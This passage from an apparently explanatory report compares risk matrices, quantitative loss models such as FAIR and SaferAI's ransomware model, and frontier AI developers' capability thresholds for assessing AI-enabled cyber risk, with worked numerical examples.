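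Thomas and colleagues also tested how much the ranking depends on the limits of the probability bands. They kept the lowest band at 1% or less and made the upper limit of each later band a fixed multiple of the one before. On the usual scale, where 6 is worst, the well-control problem ranks first if the multiple is 2.15. At 2.20 it ranks last, and the other two outcomes tie for first. At 2.25 the blowout ranks last. None of these multiples is more correct than the others, so a designer could change the firm's top priority without meaning to.

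Their last measure is the lie factor, which divides the percentage increase in the real quantity by the percentage increase in its score. In the drilling example, the middle of the impact band rises from $625,000 to $3 million between ratings 3 and 4. The loss increases by 380% and the rating by 33%, so the lie factor is 11.4. A factor of 1 would mean that the score grew in proportion to the loss.

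All nine papers assessed had an average lie factor above 1 on at least one axis. One paper's factors were 96 for consequences and 5,935 for probability, while another's were 1 and 3. The true figures would be higher, because the calculation left out each matrix's unlimited top impact band to avoid an infinite result.

A high lie factor is better evidence that readers will misjudge how far apart two risks are than that the matrix ranks them wrongly. A scale on which each band is ten times the last will always have a high lie factor, even if it puts every pair of losses in the right order. The UK experiments by Sutherland and colleagues support the concern about misjudged distances, since people did much better when the labels grew in proportion to the bands.

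### A test on infections from donated blood

Vatanpour and colleagues tested whether Cox's "worse than useless" result appears in real data. They chose infections spread by blood transfusion because Canada had estimates of how common each one was between 1987 and 1996. Their matrix covered 12 hazards, from HIV to mild viruses that most carriers never notice. Each frequency band was ten times higher than the one below it, and they scored each infection's severity from 10 to 100,000 based on its likely complications and treatment.

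The data had the strong negative correlation that Cox's example requires (−0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse ranking). The matrix still ranked the real hazards correctly across colours. For example, the Epstein-Barr virus was yellow, with a calculated risk of 90, while the TT virus was green, with a risk of 3. But range compression was severe, with risks in the green area running from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference.

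Vatanpour and colleagues could produce a ranking error only by adding invented hazards. They fitted a curve to the real data and used it to generate four more points in a gap in the data. Two of these points fell in the matrix's yellow zone, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while TT virus fell in the green zone despite having a risk of 10 on the same curve.

The result is encouraging for users of matrices, but the test was weak. The real data contained no high or very high risks, probably because blood services had already worked to eliminate them. A matrix for new AI capabilities has to rank risks before anyone has had time to reduce them. Vatanpour and colleagues recommend first checking whether frequency and severity are likely to be negatively correlated, and keeping matrices as one input to a decision.

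### What better design can fix

Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, argues that critics base their analysis on badly designed matrices. Almost nobody uses a two-by-two matrix at work, for instance, and multiplying ratings is a known, easily fixed mistake. Talbot also points out that Cox recommended using matrices with caution rather than abandoning them.

A larger grid doesn't remove the error, though the objection to the two-by-two example is partly fair. In a five-by-five matrix with equal bands from 0 to 1 and Lancaster's risk levels, a risk with a likelihood and severity of 0.38 scores 2 × 2 = 4, which is low, and has an expected loss of 0.144. A risk with a likelihood of 0.05 and a severity of 0.9 scores 1 × 5 = 5, which is moderate, but its expected loss is only 0.045. Adding the ratings instead of multiplying them would widen the gap in scores, to 4 against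 6.

Talbot also objects that "blowout" and the other drilling outcomes have many possible causes and are too vague to rate with any tool. Better descriptions might change the ratings, but the scale reversal would affect any risks with the same ratings. The 30 papers are also hard to dismiss as examples picked to make matrices look bad, since all of them presented the method as best practice.

Talbot's reply is more convincing on centring bias, the tendency to avoid the ends of a scale. In the six papers with enough data to check, Thomas and colleagues found 83% of probability ratings and 52% of consequence ratings in the middle of the scale. Talbot argues that most risks belong there, because a firm deals with disasters that are likely to happen and doesn't list trivial ones. On a five-point scale, an even spread would put 60% of ratings in the middle three, so the 52% for consequences is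 not evidence of bias.

#### Logarithmic axes

A more substantial repair is to use logarithmic axes, where each band is a fixed multiple of the one below, such as ten times. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, argues that these axes better separate hazards of very different sizes. Slides from the safety consultancy Primatech also identify linear axes as a problem. On a logarithmic grid, the curves of equal risk become straight diagonals, so cells on the same diagonal cover the same range of expected losses.

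The ratings then need to be added, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original quantities. The UK Ministry of Defence reproduces a shipping matrix from the International Maritime Organization that adds a frequency index to a severity index, and the sum can be read as the logarithm of the risk.

Suppose our firm assigns a likelihood score of 1 for frequencies of 0.001 to 0.01 a year and 2 for 0.01 to 0.1. It keeps a score of 4 for losses of $10 million to $100 million and adds tenfold bands up to 7, for losses of $10 billion to $100 billion. The $11 million risk now scores 2 + 4 = 6 and the $50 billion risk scores 1 + 7 = 8, so the two risks rank in the right order.

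With tenfold bands on both axes, a risk that scores at least two points more than another always has the larger expected loss. If the scores are one point apart, the lower-scoring risk may still have an expected loss almost ten times as large. Risks with the same score can differ almost 100-fold, and the Ministry of Defence gives the same figure for the range within a single cell. Logarithmic axes therefore prevent the largest ranking errors but not the smaller ones. They also need upper and lower limits that cover every risk on the register, or they will have the same problem as a matrix with an unlimited top band.

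Multiplying the usual 1-to-5 labels on a logarithmic grid would undo much of this, because it can reverse the order that adding them gives. Drinking-water plans in Alberta use a related method, scoring each risk's frequency and consequence and placing it on the matrix according to the product of the two scores. Vatanpour and colleagues think this probably avoids rankings that are worse than random, if the scores are valid.

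#### Colours and severity levels

Cox's colouring rules are an easier fix, because a firm can apply them without changing its scales. They prevent a green risk from being larger than a red one, but only if every loss band has an upper limit. They don't help rank risks of the same colour, and a yellow risk can still be larger than a red one or smaller than a green one.

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), which uses rainfall warnings as an example, evaluates a forecast by scoring each severity column except the lowest and adding the scores, instead of multiplying one certainty rating by one severity rating. It argues, without a formal proof, that multiplying certainty by severity is inconsistent with using matrices coherently, and identifies this as the essence of Cox's criticism. For a cyber risk, separate columns would let a firm record a spread of possible losses, as the MIT-led survey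 did, but the firm would need a separate estimate for each column.

#### Errors that remain

Krisper lists 24 problems with matrices and ordinal scales, and several, such as rounding at the edge of a band, have little to do with colours or axes. In one example, a car leaks half a litre of oil a week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. The car rates 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, so it scores 6. The plane rates 4 for impact, but "every six months" falls between yearly (1) and monthly (2). Krisper rounds down, so the plane scores 4 and ranks below the car, whereas rounding up would give it 8 and rank it above. The plane leaks 200 litres a year, nearly eight times the car's 26, though Krisper puts the car's total at about 100.

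Krisper acknowledges that some of the 24 problems also affect quantitative models. A firm can leave out an important factor whichever method it uses, and it may wait years to find out whether its assessment was right.

Splitting one risk into several entries can also lower its rating, a problem the Ministry of Defence calls "accident splitting". Suppose a firm expects a break-in through its remote-access software once in 20 years. On COSO's scale that is a likelihood of 4, and with an impact of 4 the score is 16, or high. If the security team instead lists three separate flaws, each expected to lead to a break-in once in 60 years, every entry gets a likelihood of 2 and a score of 8, or moderate, although the total risk is the same. Logarithmic axes wouldn't prevent this, because a matrix doesn't add entries together. The Ministry of Defence advises against using a matrix as the only technique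 for complex or high-consequence issues.

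## The case for quantitative risk models

Supporters of quantitative models want organisations to replace all ratings with probabilities and amounts of money. The simplest way to do this needs little more than a spreadsheet. A firm that writes down yearly probabilities can add them together, so splitting a risk into several entries doesn't hide it.

### A register in probabilities and dollars

Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen call this simplest version a one-for-one substitution, because each part of a risk matrix gets a quantitative replacement. *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*, Actica Consulting's slides on Hubbard and Seiersen's book of the same name, lists the replacements. The likelihood rating becomes the probability that the event happens in a given period. The impact rating becomes a range that the assessor is 90% sure will contain the loss (a 90% confidence interval).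 The grid becomes a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance of losing at least a given amount in a year.

Suppose our firm rewrites three AI-related entries in January, using made-up but plausible numbers.

| Risk | Yearly probability | 90% interval for the loss | Average loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals break in through the remote-access software | 1.5% | $0.5m to $20m | $5.9m | $89,000 |
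| An employee pays a fraudster who uses an AI-cloned voice | 30% | $50,000 to $1m | $0.34m | $102,000 |
| The firm's own AI agent leaks customer data | 1.5% | $2m to $100m | $28.7m | $430,000 |

The averages come from an assumed lognormal distribution of losses, which has a long tail of large values. Half of all break-ins would cost less than $3.2 million, but a few very expensive ones pull the average up to $5.9 million.

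A matrix might give the voice fraud and the data leak similar scores, 4 × 2 = 8 and 2 × 5 = 10, even though the data leak's expected loss is over four times as large.

To plot the curve, the firm simulates many years in a spreadsheet. For each year, the spreadsheet draws a random number for every risk to decide whether it happens. If it does, the spreadsheet draws a loss from that risk's distribution. It then adds up the year's losses. The share of years with total losses of at least $10 million gives one point on the curve.

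In December, someone releases a model that lets any gang break into the remote-access software, and the firm raises its estimate of the probability of a break-in to 12%. The expected loss from break-ins rises to about $710,000 a year. If the three risks are independent, the curve changes as follows.

| Total loss in a year | Chance in January | Chance in December |
|---|---|---|
| At least $1m | 4% | 13% |
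| At least $5m | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| At least $10m | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| At least $50m | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The chance of losing at least $1 million roughly triples, while the chance of losing at least $50 million changes much less, because most losses that large come from the data leak. A firm that could survive a $5 million loss but not a $50 million one might still work on the data leak first. The matrix would show only that the break-in's score had risen from 8 to 16.

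The firm can also work out what a safeguard is worth. If new remote-access software would cut the probability of a break-in from 12% to 3%, it would save the firm about $530,000 a year on average, which the firm can compare with the software's price.

Defenders of scoring object that the 12% comes from the same judgement as a rating of 4 and only looks better founded. In their book chapter *Risk Matrices, Lie Factors, Misconceptions, and Other Obstacles to Measuring Risk*, Hubbard and Seiersen reply that quantitative methods measurably improve risk assessments, and that anyone with the technical skills to work in cybersecurity can use them. In conference slides, Hubbard (2024) adds that some subjective methods outperform others, and that the most popular structured methods raise people's confidence while making their judgements worse.

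Even if the assessor's judgement is no better, the new format records more of what they believe. An interval from $0.5 million to $20 million shows that the firm is very unsure what a break-in would cost, whereas an impact rating of 4 looks the same whether the assessor is confident or guessing. People can also check the figures against actual losses. If an assessor's 90% intervals contain the actual loss only half the time, the intervals are too narrow.

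A small amount of data can also help. Actica Consulting's slides include the "rule of five". If a firm asks five randomly chosen victims of similar break-ins what recovery cost them, there is a 93.75% chance that the median cost for all such victims lies between the lowest and highest answers. The median falls outside that range only if all five answers are above the median or all five are below it, and each outcome has a 1 in 32 chance. The range is for the median, so individual losses can vary much more. The rule also requires answers from five victims, and a new kind of AI-enabled attack may not have any victims yet.

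### Splitting a probability into attempts and successes

The firm's 12% combines how often criminals try to break in with how often they succeed. FAIR, short for Factor Analysis of Information Risk, is a standard way to separate such factors. The Open Group's *O-RT* standard defines FAIR's terms, and the companion *O-RA Standard* covers the analysis, including which factor to model and which distribution to use. Newer versions of both have dropped a quantitative example that used a qualitative scale.

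FAIR divides risk into how often a loss happens and how large it is. It then divides frequency into the number of attempts and the chance that an attempt succeeds, and size into primary losses, such as the cost of recovery, and secondary losses, such as fines and lawsuits.

Suppose that in January the firm expects one serious attempt every two years, each with a 3% chance of success. That gives 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015 break-ins a year, which matches the 1.5% in the register. In December it expects three attempts a year, each with a 4% chance of success, or 0.12 break-ins a year. Most of the increase comes from the number of attempts, which the firm can't control. It can lower the success rate, and it can limit the damage by keeping backups that an intruder can't reach.

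The split also makes the effect of AI easier to discuss. Someone who disagrees with the 12% can say whether they expect fewer attempts or a lower success rate, and the firm can look for evidence on that point.

### Modelling the uplift from AI

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, extend this approach to whole classes of AI-enabled attack. They work at SaferAI, a research organisation, and want developers and regulators to estimate the harm from a model as well as its capabilities. For misuse of AI, they multiply four factors:

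*Yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success*

The first of their six steps is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. Their cyber categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep the plausible ones that matter most, preferring attacks that have happened before. They classify attackers on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from OC1 (amateur hackers) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states).

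The second step is to break each scenario into parts that an expert can estimate. The most detailed part is the probability of success, which the model divides into the stages of an attack. If the attacker has to complete every stage, the model multiplies the probabilities. If any one of several methods is enough and the attacker can try them all, the model multiplies the chances of failure and subtracts the result from 1. For example, two independent methods with success rates of 30% and 40% give 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58%. A third rule covers attackers who have to pick one method because trying it rules out the others.

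Dividing a risk model into more stages gives experts narrower questions, which they find easier, but it also makes the model more likely to leave out a route that an attacker could take. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for each stage, so the combined estimate may not describe any attack that could happen.

Third, the modellers estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get little or no help from AI. They base these estimates on past incidents and published statistics, and a specialist reviews them. To test the review, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, along with the reasons given for those three, and the reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that review can catch gross errors, though it was a single test with one person.

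The fourth step is to choose measurements of AI capability, usually benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. In the fifth step, experts estimate how each factor changes with capability. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at one stage if it had full access to a model whose hardest solvable task was X. A task is solvable if the model succeeds at it more than nine times out of ten.

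AI can change four factors in a risk model. It may attract criminals who previously lacked the skill, let each group attack more often, improve the odds of success at some stages of an attack, or increase the damage. A likelihood rating combines the first three factors into one number.

For each question, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. They answer twice, with a group discussion in between, in a variant of the Delphi method used in the MIT-led survey. Murray and colleagues report that one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the subject area.

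In the sixth step, a computer turns each answer into a probability distribution and runs a simulation much like the firm's. In every run it picks one expert at random and draws all the factors from that expert's distributions, so it never combines an optimist's attack rate with a pessimist's damage figure. The simulation produces a range of totals, which also shows how much the experts differ.

### A ransomware model from start to finish

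Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Their most detailed example is ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. In this example, the attackers are groups of about ten experienced people with around $1 million in resources (OC3 on RAND's scale). The targets are companies with 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million.

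The baseline has 10 such groups, each making 200 attempts a year. Attackers rarely publish their failures, so the figure of 200 is a compromise between three rough estimates of 150, 350 and 400. Murray and colleagues put the 5th and 95th percentiles at 75 and 500.

The model divides an attack into 11 stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attacker behaviour. Two preparatory stages have a 100% success rate in the model. The table shows the most likely values for the other nine.

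| Attack stage | Without AI | With the best models of October 2025 | With models that saturate the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Discovery | 85% | 81% | 81% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Collection | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Command and control | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 91% | 91% |
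| Impact | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| All nine multiplied | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |

Every stage in the baseline has at least a 50% chance of success, but only about one attack in 16 gets through all nine. Small improvements at several stages therefore compound. The experts didn't estimate uplift for stages with a baseline of 85% or more, so the small changes in those rows come from how the simulation handles uncertainty.

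A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million in the baseline. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this. The ransom adds an average of $165,000 per victim, because only about 30% of victims pay. Total harm is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or $102 million a year.

Murray and colleagues checked whether this was believable. The ten groups would collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If every ransomware criminal earned at the same rate, the total would be about $600 million, which is fairly close to the $813 million that the analytics company Chainalysis reports for 2024. The check covers only ransoms, which make up about a fifth of the modelled harm.

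#### From benchmark scores to yearly losses

The model uses two benchmarks. Cybench consists of exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of real software vulnerabilities for which companies have paid rewards. Each of the ten factors that AI might change depends on one of the two. For example, initial access depends on BountyBench and lateral movement on Cybench.

A Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows showing which variables affect which others, connects the benchmarks to the loss. The user enters the hardest task that an AI model can solve on each benchmark, and the network selects the matching estimates for every factor. The simulation then draws from those estimates 100,000 times.

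The "current" setting reflects October 2025, when the best scores were about 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The "saturated" setting assumes a model that can reliably do every task on both benchmarks.

| | Without AI | Best models of October 2025 | Benchmarks saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Most likely values multiplied | $102m | about $260m | about $590m |
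| Most likely total in the simulation | shown only as a curve | $103m | $196m |
| 5th to 95th percentile in the simulation | shown only as a curve | $8.8m to $1.75bn | $30m to $2.9bn |

The $102 million baseline can't be compared directly with the simulated $103 million, so their similarity doesn't show that AI made no difference. The baseline is a product of most likely values, while the simulated figure is the peak of a lopsided distribution, which can be far below the average. Multiplying the most likely values in all three cases is more consistent, and gives the $260 million and $590 million in the table. These figures are only a rough guide because a product of most likely values has no sound statistical meaning, as Murray and colleagues point out.

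The uncertainty is much larger than the difference between the two AI settings. With the models of October 2025, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced these estimates by playing the roles of five cybersecurity specialists. Nine human experts assessed the same scenario and expected much larger increases, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

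The range also differs from the firm's loss exceedance curve because it shows how unsure the estimators are about the average yearly harm, but not how much actual harm would vary from year to year. A 5% chance that the average exceeds $1.75 billion isn't the same as a 5% chance of losing that much in a particular year. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately, because their method probably underestimates risks where a few disasters cause most of the harm.

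The other eight scenarios used only simulated experts. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss, most of all for phishing by amateurs. In the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, it lowered the expected loss. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead or slow down already skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline did, which cut off some of the largest losses.

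No single factor explained most of the increase across the nine scenarios. Policymakers who considered only whether AI makes each attack more likely to succeed would miss the growth in the number of attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures yet, but they consider the models useful for comparing risks and deciding where to put defences.

### Risk thresholds and new evidence

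Other industries set limits on risk itself. The US aviation regulator limits failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely to less than one per billion flight hours. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a follow-up post from SaferAI, cites US nuclear regulators' benchmark of less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years.

The first systematic study of nuclear reactor risk, published in 1975, drew heavy criticism, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had traced most of the risk to seemingly minor events instead of the catastrophic failures that regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident later that decade began with one of these seemingly minor events. SaferAI argues that even poor estimates can be useful if they show people which assumptions to examine. The case for quantitative estimates is weaker for AI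 in one respect, because AI models change far more from year to year than reactor designs do.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using Bayesian networks to set similar limits for AI. They object to developers' current thresholds partly because these are yes-or-no cut-offs, so a small difference on an uncertain capability test can decide whether a model counts as safe or risky. They also criticise vague words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and argue that comparing a model with earlier AI models, instead of with a world without AI, can make a gradual rise in risk look acceptable.

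Modelers would first break a threshold into measurable variables, such as an attacker's skill or the quality of the malicious messages a model writes. Each variable becomes a node with a few possible states, and each state gets a probability. The initial probabilities come from past data, tests and experts. Where data are scarce, an expert's estimate can count as a certain number of observations, with a higher number for a more confident expert. Real observations then gradually outweigh the estimate as they accumulate.

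The network then revises its probabilities whenever new evidence comes in. Suppose our firm estimates a 10% chance that a newly released open model can reliably break into its remote-access software. The yearly probability of a break-in is 12% if the model can do it and 1.5% if it can't, so the overall probability is 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 1.5%, or about 2.6%.

An independent laboratory now tests the model on a realistic copy of a company network. The firm thinks a capable model would pass 90% of the time and an incapable one 15% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each result changes the estimate as follows.

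| | Chance that the model is capable | Yearly probability of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | 2.6% |
| If it passes | 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.135) = 40% | 5.7% |
| If it fails | 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.765) = 1.3% | 1.6% |

If the firm has decided to replace the software whenever the probability exceeds 5%, a pass triggers the replacement even though the model is probably still incapable. A yes-or-no rule would treat the pass as proof that the model is capable. A second test could raise or lower the probability again.

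The calculation takes less than a second, so a network could produce a new estimate within days of a model's release if testers work that fast and experts have already said how the test relates to the risk. For a new kind of test, the experts have to be asked again, which may take weeks.

Setting a limit for a whole category of risk takes more work than setting the firm's 5% rule. Murray and colleagues suggest estimating how much of the category each modelled scenario represents, then dividing the overall limit among the scenarios. The developer can then calculate how effective its safeguards must be to keep each scenario's risk below its share of the limit. Their nine scenarios cover only part of cyber risk, so adding up their risks doesn't give the total for the category. Jackson and colleagues illustrate their approach with AI-assisted phishing and don't propose a definitive limit.

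#### Evidence from 2026

Estimates can improve as direct measurements replace expert opinion. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) carried out a human uplift study, which compares how people perform with and without AI. SaferAI's researchers want to publish predictions before such studies and then check them against the results.

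Records of misuse can also feed into the models. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) at Anthropic studied 832 accounts linked to malicious activity and sorted the users' AI activity into the same MITRE categories that SaferAI uses. They question whether technical sophistication is a good guide to how much risk an attacker poses. This matters for SaferAI's scenarios because they group attackers largely by skill and resources.

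SaferAI also plans to use more than two benchmarks, adding realistic simulated networks, incident trackers and transcripts of models at work. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, recommends the scenario-building part of this approach, in which companies describe who would attack, the stages of the attack and its estimated impact. A company that has done this has the structure for a quantitative model but still needs the probabilities.

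Critics can also test a numerical forecast. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage as the baseline and yearly losses hardly change, its developers have to explain why. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage is much harder to disprove. But AI models and defences both change during the year, so it may be hard to tell which caused a change in losses.

### Bringing time into the models

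Most of these models assume that conditions stay constant over the period they cover. The firm's register uses a constant rate for one year, and the SaferAI network estimates a year's harm at a fixed level of AI capability. A user can compare the network's estimates for October 2025 capabilities with those for models that saturate the benchmarks, but the network doesn't estimate when models will reach that level.

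Murray and colleagues chose a static network because they considered it more practical for a one-year forecast with little data. Markov models and stochastic Petri nets, which follow a system as it moves from one state to another, could represent the timing of events, but they need many more estimates, including rates that people seldom observe.

The ransomware model also assumes that attackers already have unrestricted access to the AI model, so its diffusion lag is zero. Murray and colleagues left out the chance that attackers can get this access because determined attackers could currently get around most safeguards, but they suggest adding it as a factor. That factor would matter more for an AI model that only vetted customers can use.

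Defenders in the model don't react either. In the discussion under SaferAI's post, a critic argued that attacks would multiply if they proved very profitable, and that companies would spend more on security if losses rose. The critic would rather ask experts directly for the total risk, so they can account for such effects. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a total alone doesn't show where the risk comes from. It agreed that the models' biggest drawback is probably that they are static, and hopes to use both approaches and compare the results.

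A risk model from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) handles timing differently, by making its forecast conditional. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* examines malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. In a small pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters estimated damage in 2026 with and without the assumption that AI able to help attackers develop the most powerful exploits was widely available. Under that assumption, their median estimate of expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, and the median probability of at least one attack costing $10 billion or more roughly tripled.

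The forecast doesn't include the probability of its condition, but a user can add it. If the capability would triple expected damage by being widely available all year, and there is a 25% chance of that happening, expected damage is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3, or 1.5 times the level without it.

The same step works for the SaferAI network, whose benchmark node can hold a probability for each capability level instead of a single known score. Forecasters could give a set of probabilities for each quarter, and the network would produce an estimate for that quarter.

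Our firm can do this in its spreadsheet. In January it doesn't know when criminals will be able to use a model that can break into its remote-access software. Suppose it combines a forecast of when the capability will first exist with a forecast of how long it will then take to reach criminals, and gets the middle column below. The chance of a break-in per quarter is 0.375% before criminals have the capability and 3% afterward. These are the earlier yearly figures divided by four.

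| Quarter | Chance that criminals have the capability | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 0% | 0.4% |
| April to June | 10% | 0.6% |
| July to September | 25% | 1.0% |
| October to December | 50% | 1.7% |

The probability for the year is about 3.7%, compared with 1.5% if the firm assumes nothing will change. The expected loss rises from $89,000 to about $220,000. Nearly half the risk falls in the last quarter, so the firm can see how soon it would need new software in place.

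The result depends heavily on the forecast. If every chance in the table came one quarter earlier, with 70% for the last quarter, the yearly probability would be 5.6%. The firm would then be over its 5% limit in January, before anyone had released a capable model.

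## The case for capability thresholds

The firm's quarterly forecast depends on a guess about when criminals will be able to use a capable model. To avoid relying on that guess, supporters of capability thresholds want AI developers to decide in advance which safeguards each dangerous capability requires, then apply them whenever a model reaches it. This doesn't require ranking the capability against fire or fraud. The approach is widespread. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview from a research group that tests AI models, covers twelve developers, most of which set thresholds and compare them with test results.

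The simplest threshold scheme pairs each level with one action. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes one in which the developer releases a model at the "moderate" level, holds it back at "high" and stops development at "critical".

### OpenAI's admission test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) selects capabilities to track and then sets levels for each. OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that meets five criteria.

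| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Is there a causal path from the capability to severe harm? |
| Measurable | Can tests closely track the potential for that harm? |
| Severe | Could it kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage? |
| Net new | Was the outcome out of reach with existing tools, such as those of 2021? |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Once the outcome occurs, do people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it? |

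Three areas qualified in April 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's fifth criterion resembles COSO's velocity rating, but it is a yes-or-no test, and a slow harm can pass it. Suppose one capability could let attackers shut down power grids within minutes, and another could let them poison groundwater that nobody can clean, with deaths spread over ten years. On COSO's scale they score 5 and 1 for speed of onset, so with equal likelihood and impact, the first has five times the L × I × V score of the second. Both pass OpenAI's test, and the difference in speed then has no effect on their priority. A slow harm that people could reverse would fail the test, however likely it was.

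This avoids having to decide how much weight to give velocity. However, the criterion covers only time to harm, so it doesn't distinguish a capability that arrives overnight from one that develops over years. OpenAI does measure the pace of progress in one of its thresholds. One way for AI self-improvement to reach "Critical" is for models to improve by a full generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The worry is that new risks would then emerge faster than OpenAI could identify and reduce them.

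The cyber category has two thresholds. The second involves zero-day exploits, which are attacks on software flaws that the makers don't yet know about.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws | Build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
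| What OpenAI must do | Meet its High standards for security, for misuse safeguards before external release, and for misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

A model that could reliably break into our firm's remote-access software would probably count as High under OpenAI's framework. At the Critical level, the framework prescribes a halt while OpenAI works out what the safeguards should be, instead of naming them in advance.

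### Probability returns in 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which followed in 2026, is designed to meet Californian and European rules. OpenAI still uses the earlier document for its own approach to the most serious risks. The new framework sets a lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, and its definition of a systemic risk has no speed test.

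OpenAI uses three capability tiers for cyber risk. The upper two repeat most of the wording of High and Critical, and the lowest covers help that people could get from public sources, or technical help with known methods of attack. The tiers come with examples instead of a list of required safeguards. OpenAI also estimates the probability and severity of cyber harm, so it is again using both axes of the risk matrix alongside the capability tiers. It won't deploy a model if the risk that remains after safeguards is unacceptable.

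The framework also allows for error in the tests. OpenAI treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do. It has treated some models as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that they had crossed it.

### Forecasts and margins in the EU's code

The EU's code of practice accepts risk estimates in the form of scores, but its *Safety and Security Chapter* also requires capability tiers for the main risks, including cyber offence. Measure 4.1 requires the tiers to be measurable and at least one to be above the model's current level, so the developer always has a next level to watch for.

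Under Measure 1.1, developers describe the safeguards they would need at each tier. They also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The forecast may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and developers must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. A defender can use a forecast such as "a 30% chance by June and 70% by December" to decide how soon to start work, but can't use a velocity rating that way. The forecast covers only the developer's own models, so our firm would still need a separate estimate of the diffusion lag.

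Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin that allows for capability gains after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and people getting around the safeguards. The code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", without specifying a size. Under Measure 4.2, if a developer can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, the developer must act before going further.

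### What other developers watch for

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares its members' thresholds as of January 2026. The thresholds of OpenAI's competitors are shortened here.

| Developer | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Material help that lets a moderately skilled person find new, high-value flaws and automate attacks on them |
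| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Meta | Automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network; automated zero-day attacks on popular software before defenders can find and patch the flaws; widespread economic damage from scaled-up fraud |
| Microsoft | Four levels, from help with gathering public information to novel attacks on hardened targets |

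The thresholds repeatedly describe two kinds of model, one that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and one that carries out whole attacks by itself. Only Meta's second threshold directly compares the attacker's speed with the defenders' response time. A capability could cross the others whether defenders needed a day or a year to patch.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges the vagueness that Jackson and colleagues criticise, and lists as an open question how much evidence is needed to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

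Anthropic has since changed its approach. The threshold table in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic assesses cyber offence in a separate compliance framework with its own tiers.

### How a threshold buys time

A made-up example shows how much warning a threshold can give. A developer scores its models from 0 to 100 on private cyber tests and sets its threshold at 80. Scores are rising by 5 points a month. The developer tests every two months, and the necessary safeguards take four months to build.

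If the developer waits for a score of 80 before starting work, the safeguards will be four months late, or up to six if the model crosses the threshold just after a test. It therefore needs an earlier alarm, and it can calculate how far below the threshold to put it:

*Margin = monthly gain × (months between tests + months to build safeguards)*

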